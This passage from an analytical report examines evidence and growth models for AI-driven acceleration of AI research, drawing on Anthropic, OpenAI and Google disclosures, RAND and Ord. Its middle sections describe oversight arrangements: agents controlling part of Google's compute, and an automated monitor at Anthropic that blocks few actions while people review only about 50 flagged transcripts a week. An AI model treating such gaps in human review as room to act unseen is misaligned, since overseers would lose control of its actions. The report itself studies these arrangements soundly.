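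This is the best published evidence of an effect, but outsiders can't check all of it. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and no other change of pace. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears directly on whether the acceleration will continue.

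OpenAI has published a measure that could make changes of pace easier to see. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports how well successive models predict text they did not see in training. The measure, log-perplexity, is

L = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens. Lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's recent models score below 0.8. If the logarithm is the natural one, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to at least 45%.

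This measure remains useful even after models get every question on a benchmark right. It can show that progress has sped up, but not why, because more chips, better data and human ideas also lower it.

Google DeepMind has made the strongest claim about AI's effect on its own development, with the least data to support it. Its head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* at the end of November that AI's part in improving its successors was driving the recent leap in Gemini's abilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He credited recursive self-improvement with only part of the progress and gave no figure for the gain (unwire.hk, 2026, *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督*).

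Google released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks, but it designed them for different uses, and they may share much of their development. The number of releases is therefore a poor measure of how fast the underlying technology is improving.

### Where people still decide

Perhaps more importantly, Kavukcuoglu also disclosed that agents directly control part of the computing power set aside for Gemini and use it to run experiments on their own, according to GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026). In some parts of the research process, they test hypotheses, build and train trial models, and evaluate the results. Google expects the agents' share of computing power to grow.

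Computing power is scarce at all these companies, so whoever controls it largely determines which ideas get tested. Google has not said how much of its computing power the agents use, and agents can choose experiments within a budget without setting the budget itself. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) still depends on people, and Google says it will keep human oversight. In October, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said, "We are pretty far from the end state of RSI," according to Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*.

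At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of the tokens that its coding agents write, but the agents could have a large influence on plans anyway, because a decision may take one sentence while the code to carry it out takes thousands of lines.

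Anthropic tested judgment more directly by finding 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn and asking several models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

Because Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly, the test does not show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than researchers. A model with usually worse judgment than theirs could still win most of these comparisons. The rise from 51% to 64% is more meaningful because every model faced the same moments, and it suggests that models are getting better at choosing the next step. Anthropic says that large gaps remain in a different skill, choosing which problem to investigate.

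People can also still slow the process down. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra model after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. Within a week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning and related experiments on models of that class fell by 59.2%. But researchers moved much of their work to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

### How far the research is multi-agent

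About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August, according to Mint. That is three times as many as worked on the Navier–Stokes proof, but it is a total across the company's projects, not the size of a single swarm. Many of the agents may have been working alone or in small groups for different people.

More of OpenAI's researchers now run four or more agents at once, counting helper agents. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the heaviest 1% of users at the company in June regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day, spread over several agents. That is equivalent to two or three agents working around the clock.

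The companies' everyday research is therefore multi-agent in the sense that many agents work at once and some direct others. None of these disclosures includes a budget-matched comparison that would show how much the agents gain from working together. The clearest evidence of that gain from inside a company is still Anthropic's experiment with nine agents that shared their findings.

At this scale, people can't follow what each agent does. An automated monitor checks every action on Anthropic's platform before it happens. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, but only about 50 reach a person. People therefore supervise the goals and results, and other AI systems supervise nearly all the steps in between.

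### What the companies do not report

*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, identifies three things that AI companies do not report systematically: how much of their research is automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, and how much of each model's improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. It also finds that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

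Anthropic's index partly addresses the first of these, but it comes from one company using its own method. Kavukcuoglu's remarks concern the second but include no number. The third matters most for claims about recursive self-improvement, and none of the three companies has published a figure for it.

A company could estimate how much AI contributes to a new model by recording who proposed each change, then training smaller models with and without the changes that came from AI. This would miss the human ideas that researchers had time to test only because agents did the rest of the work. To include these, the company could randomly assign some projects an older AI assistant for a few months and compare their results with those of projects using the newest one.

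For now, the public relies on the information companies choose to release. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called these releases patchy and voluntary. The September disclosures are much more detailed than earlier ones, but the companies still chose which figures to include. OpenAI says governments should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to internal systems and data comparable to its employees' access.

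## Whether more AI researchers would produce accelerating progress

AI companies already have tens of thousands of agents working on research, and each efficiency improvement lets them run more on the same chips. More researchers usually speed up a field, but ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Economists weigh these effects with a simple growth model. Most of the dispute about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI progress keeps speeding itself up, is about the model's two exponents or what the model leaves out.

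### The standard model

Let A be the quality of AI algorithms, measured by how much AI work a single chip can do. If a new method does the same work on half as many chips, A has doubled. Let R be research effort, which can be thought of as the number of researchers. The model gives the yearly growth rate of A, written g, as

g = θ · R^λ · A^(−β).

Here θ is a constant that sets the overall pace, λ measures how well research can be done in parallel, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2^0.6 ≈ 1.5 times as fast. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A slows the same researchers to 2^(−0.4) ≈ 76% of their earlier pace.

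While people do the research, better algorithms don't add researchers. Once AI does it, they do, because the same chips can run more agents. With C for the amount of computing power, R = C · A, and the growth rate becomes

g = θ · C^λ · A^(λ−β).

With C fixed, growth speeds up as A rises only if λ is greater than β. Toby Ord derives this version in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

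Small differences in β matter a great deal. The table assumes that λ is 0.6 and that the first doubling of A takes six months.

| β | Time for each further doubling | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 13% less than the one before | 2.9 years |
| 0.6 | The same | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 15% more than the one before | 10 years |

In the first row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many more doublings would fit into the following year. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects that to happen. The model has to fail before then, but it could still describe a long period of accelerating progress.

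### How much a swarm loses to overlap

Ord's estimate that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms comes from a post called *Swarm Scaling*, about agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, quotes the main comparison. A swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each member therefore wrote only half as much as the single agent, and because the members work at the same time, the swarm could finish in half the time. If four agents are twice as fast as one, then

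4^λ = 2, so λ = 0.5.

That is the bottom of Ord's range. At the top, four agents would be about 2.6 times as fast as one.

Larger groups of agents lose a larger share of their effort to duplicated work and coordination. Ten agents do the work of three to five working without overlap. Ten thousand do the work of only 100 to 630, a loss of 94% to 99%. Going from ten thousand agents to a million would multiply the useful effort by only 10 to 25.

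The growth model needs a λ for a whole research programme, which may differ from the λ for one task. Agents working on different problems can duplicate less of each other's work, but they still compete for the same chips. Understanding AI suggests that research swarms could do better than Ord's range, because teams have helped most on long tasks with checkable progress and companies are still learning how to train agents to cooperate.

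The range is close to economists' estimates of λ for teams of people, which matters because the best evidence about β comes from human research. Ord had hoped to find a lower λ, since that would have made an intelligence explosion less likely.

### Estimating β from history

Nobody can observe β directly, but past growth rates show how it compares with λ. If A has grown at a steady rate, R^λ must have risen exactly as fast as A^β, which means that

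λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of R).

For example, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of about three each year. If research effort doubled each year over the same period, λ/β would be ln 3 / ln 2 ≈ 1.6, and AI research could accelerate with a fixed supply of chips. If research effort quadrupled each year, the ratio would be about 0.8 and progress would slow.

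In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared software improvement with growth in research effort, which they measured by the number of human researchers. Using evidence from several areas of machine learning and computer science, they found that software probably improved faster than effort grew. This is the main quantitative argument for an intelligence explosion that needs no new chips.

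Their result applies to agents only if λ for agents is not much lower than λ for people. If the historical ratio is 1.2 and λ for human researchers is 0.6, then β is 0.5. In that case, progress accelerates if λ for agents is 0.7, but only continues at a steady exponential rate if it is 0.5. Ord's range therefore runs from the threshold for acceleration to a fairly strong explosion. A λ of 0.3 would put agents well below the threshold.

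The comparison probably overstates the case for an explosion, because researchers also had increasing computing power for their experiments. Some of the progress that Eth and Davidson compare with the number of researchers must have come from the extra chips. If research effort includes those chips, it grew faster than the number of researchers, and the ratio is lower.

### A ceiling on useful parallel work

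Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that the standard model implausibly lets a company make progress as fast as it likes by adding enough researchers. In Trammell's example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. A good simulator of the factory would let them test more ideas at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology", a term that also covers software that coordinates teams of agents.

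In Trammell's model, useful research effort equals the effort available, up to a limit P, which is the most that current tools can put to use at once. There are three cases, illustrated here with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4.

- P grows at least as fast as the number of AI researchers. The standard result then holds. In the example, P has to double whenever A doubles.
- P grows more slowly than that, but fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Progress still accelerates, but less sharply. In the example, P rises by between 59% and 100% for each doubling of A.
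- P grows just fast enough to balance the increasing difficulty, which means 59% per doubling in the example. Automation may then raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

The ceiling exists partly because some experiments have to run in sequence. Each step of a training run depends on the step before it, so extra chips can run more experiments side by side but can't shorten any one of them. A company also can't avoid the wait by trying everything at once. Trammell calculates that just storing every possible version of a model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

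The other cause is coordination. A million agents are useful only if they can come up with different plans, learn from one another's results, divide up the promising directions and combine what they find.

*Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates a task as a network of steps, each of which can start only when the steps it depends on are finished. In the standard swarm, a coordinator starts a new agent on an available step whenever an existing agent runs out of steps.

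A task of this kind might have 1,000 one-hour steps, with 50 steps in the longest chain of dependent steps. One agent would need 1,000 hours, and ten agents might need little more than 100. But no swarm could finish in less than 50 hours, so the greatest possible speed-up is 20-fold. Here λ is close to 1 for a few agents and close to 0 for hundreds. A value of λ measured accurately on a small swarm could therefore be badly wrong for a large one. The same problem applies to extending Ord's estimate to ten thousand or a million agents.

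Trammell still thinks that automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion. In the past, progress was probably limited more by a lack of researchers than by a lack of ways to use them. How fast P can grow is an open question that hardly anyone has studied. Researchers could test it by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model faster, for a fixed period. They could measure how large a group can get before extra agents begin to duplicate work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

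### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

In September 2026, Naam estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research. Naam calls this estimate tentative.

The standard model offers one interpretation of the figure. When A doubles, the number of AI researchers doubles too, which allows λ/β further doublings of A before the increasing difficulty of finding ideas returns growth to its original rate. The loop sustains itself if λ/β is at least 1, so Naam's estimate corresponds to a λ/β of 0.1 to 0.2. At those values, an initial 10% improvement leads to a second one of 1% to 2%, and the whole series adds up to between 11% and 12.5%.

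A loop this weak is hard to reconcile with history if only the number of researchers matters. With a strength of 0.2 and efficiency tripling each year, research effort would have had to grow 3^5 = 243-fold a year, which it did not.

The estimate makes more sense if research depends mainly on chips. Suppose research effort combines people and chips, and that this combined effort and efficiency both tripled each year. Then λ/β is 1. But a loop running on a fixed supply of chips adds only researchers. If researchers have 15% of the weight and chips have 85%, the loop's strength is 0.15, which is within Naam's range.

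People who expect an explosion can reply that better algorithms also reduce the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Each gain in efficiency lets a company run many more experiments if it learns a lot from small models, but few or no more if it can answer the important questions only by training a model as large as its chips allow.

Naam draws on a finding that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. Taken at face value, these figures mean that experiments grew as roughly the 0.1 power of AI effort, far below Ord's λ.

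However, the same two numbers can support either side, depending on how much research the agents were doing at the start. If their work was initially worth 1% of the researchers' own, a 124-fold increase would have raised the total effort of people and agents only 2.2-fold. Experiments would then have grown as the 0.6 power of total effort, in the middle of Ord's range. If it was initially worth 10%, total effort would have risen 12-fold and the exponent would be about 0.2.

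A count of experiments also doesn't measure any improvement in their quality. On the other hand, OpenAI had more computing power by the end, so it would probably have run more experiments even without agents.

Naam also relies on the fact that OpenAI's agents could reliably complete only short tasks, of around 15 minutes, without help. This is relevant to when AI will be able to do research without people, but much less relevant to how strong the loop will be afterwards, because λ and β might be the same for a model that can finish month-long projects as for one that can't.

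METR's November investigation of Anthropic, published after Naam's estimate, allows a rough check of it. METR's central estimate implied that AI had made progress at least a third faster, and up to twice as fast. In the simple sum above, a loop of strength s multiplies progress by 1/(1−s), so these speed-ups correspond to strengths of 0.25 and 0.5. The loop would then be two to four times too weak, instead of Naam's five to ten. The low end of METR's range gives a strength of about 0.12, which agrees with Naam. Part of the speed-up could be a one-off gain from adopting agents, in which case the loop is weaker than this calculation suggests.

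So it is reasonable to read the evidence as showing that the loop does not yet sustain itself, but the factor of five to ten is very uncertain. Naam still expects rapid progress, including superhuman results in fields where answers are easy to check, and says the estimate should change as better data arrive.

### Smarter researchers and better coordination

The standard model tracks the number of AI researchers and holds the ability of each constant. Ord points out that it therefore models an explosion in labour, not intelligence. This makes it something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

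*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes this argument with figures from early 2025. The computing power available to run AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the amount of AI work each unit of computing power could do at a given level of ability was growing about tenfold. Together, these would increase AI research effort 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. Even with Ord's losses from overlap, 25 times as many agents would multiply the pace of research by 5 to 9.5. That range does not account for ideas getting harder to find.

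A company could do even better by using some of its gains to make agents faster or smarter, rather than only adding more. With a λ of 0.6, twice as many agents make research about 1.5 times as fast. If each agent instead thinks twice as fast, the thinking part of the work takes half the time, with no extra coordination. Smarter agents may help even more. Forethought's paper notes that the best human researchers in some fields are hundreds of times more productive than their peers, although their brains and years of education differ only modestly.

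The AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, also includes research taste. Better taste makes each experiment produce more progress, which would raise θ in the growth equation. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.6, progress slows down. But if each doubling of A also makes the average researcher 15% more effective, growth depends on A^(0.5+0.2−0.6) = A^0.1, and progress accelerates. A fairly small improvement in taste can therefore make progress accelerate, even without more agents working in parallel.

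It is uncertain whether taste improves this much. In the 2026 trials of AI agents as researchers, poor judgment was one of the main weaknesses, and the models tested in *rTaste* could not reliably pick their own best idea. However, Anthropic found a clear improvement from one generation to the next when it tested how models would have redirected a stalled project. No published study shows how much a given improvement in taste speeds up research.

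Trammell lists other advantages that a simple count of researchers leaves out. AI agents will presumably not leave a company to found a competitor. They can share code and experiment logs without years of training, and new copies can start with everything an earlier copy had learned. A group of agents might also become more diverse than a group of people, though for now copies of a model have much the same biases. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have made faster progress in quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein would have.

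Moving from human to AI researchers could therefore greatly raise the limit on parallel work, but only once. If the limit rose 100-fold and AI research effort grew tenfold a year, effort would reach the new limit in two years. Other developments, such as better coordination tools, could occur in that time.

Some well-informed people expect a rapid acceleration soon. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (November 2026), Christiano predicted that capabilities would improve much faster within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research the way it has automated mathematics. Christiano helped invent the method that companies use to train chatbots from human feedback, and is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Few people expected AI to advance so quickly in mathematics, which is a good reason to take the possibility of fast progress in AI research seriously.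 But mathematicians can check a proof by computer and don't have to wait for a model to train, so AI research may not advance as quickly.

### From faster research to better models

Even if λ is greater than β, progress won't necessarily become infinitely fast. The standard model assumes that every improvement immediately helps to produce the next, but a company has to design an AI model, train it and put it to work before it can contribute to its successor. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. He proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time falls towards zero fast enough, which seems very unlikely.

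Ord illustrates this with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In the model, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. Because they then run twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, the doublings stop getting shorter after the fourth. Speed then grows at a steady rate of 16-fold a year, so progress no longer accelerates, but it would still transform the industry.

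Growth could also keep accelerating with a fixed generation time if each round brought a proportionally larger improvement than the last. This growth would be faster than exponential but never infinite, and Ord considers it the default form of an explosion once the model includes generation times. In a July interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he said that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an explosion, though he found one credible.

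The generation time is also why faster research can lead to greater ability. A swarm that studies how to make models smarter does not become smarter itself, as Understanding AI points out, but the next model does. If AI made research three times as fast, a company could have in one year the model that would otherwise have taken three. That model might solve problems that no number of copies of the current one could. Naam's argument that swarms mainly add speed is therefore less reassuring for AI research than for a single mathematical problem.

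Noam Brown does not expect AI research to speed up by anything close to 100-fold soon, but he has not ruled out a threefold speed-up. Ord's range for λ helps explain the difference. Before accounting for ideas getting harder to find, a threefold speed-up takes 5 to 9 times as much research effort, while a hundredfold speed-up takes 720 to 10,000 times as much. Waiting for experiments makes a hundredfold speed-up even harder to reach. If a third of a project's time goes on experiments that nobody can shorten, even instant thinking would make the project only three times as fast.

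A threefold speed-up would be very important, but progress could then settle at the new pace, or slow down again as ideas got harder to find. Progress would keep accelerating, and become an explosion, only if each new model increased the speed-up by more than the growing difficulty of research reduced it. The clearest sign of this would be a steady fall in the time companies need to double the efficiency of their algorithms, after allowing for the chips they add.
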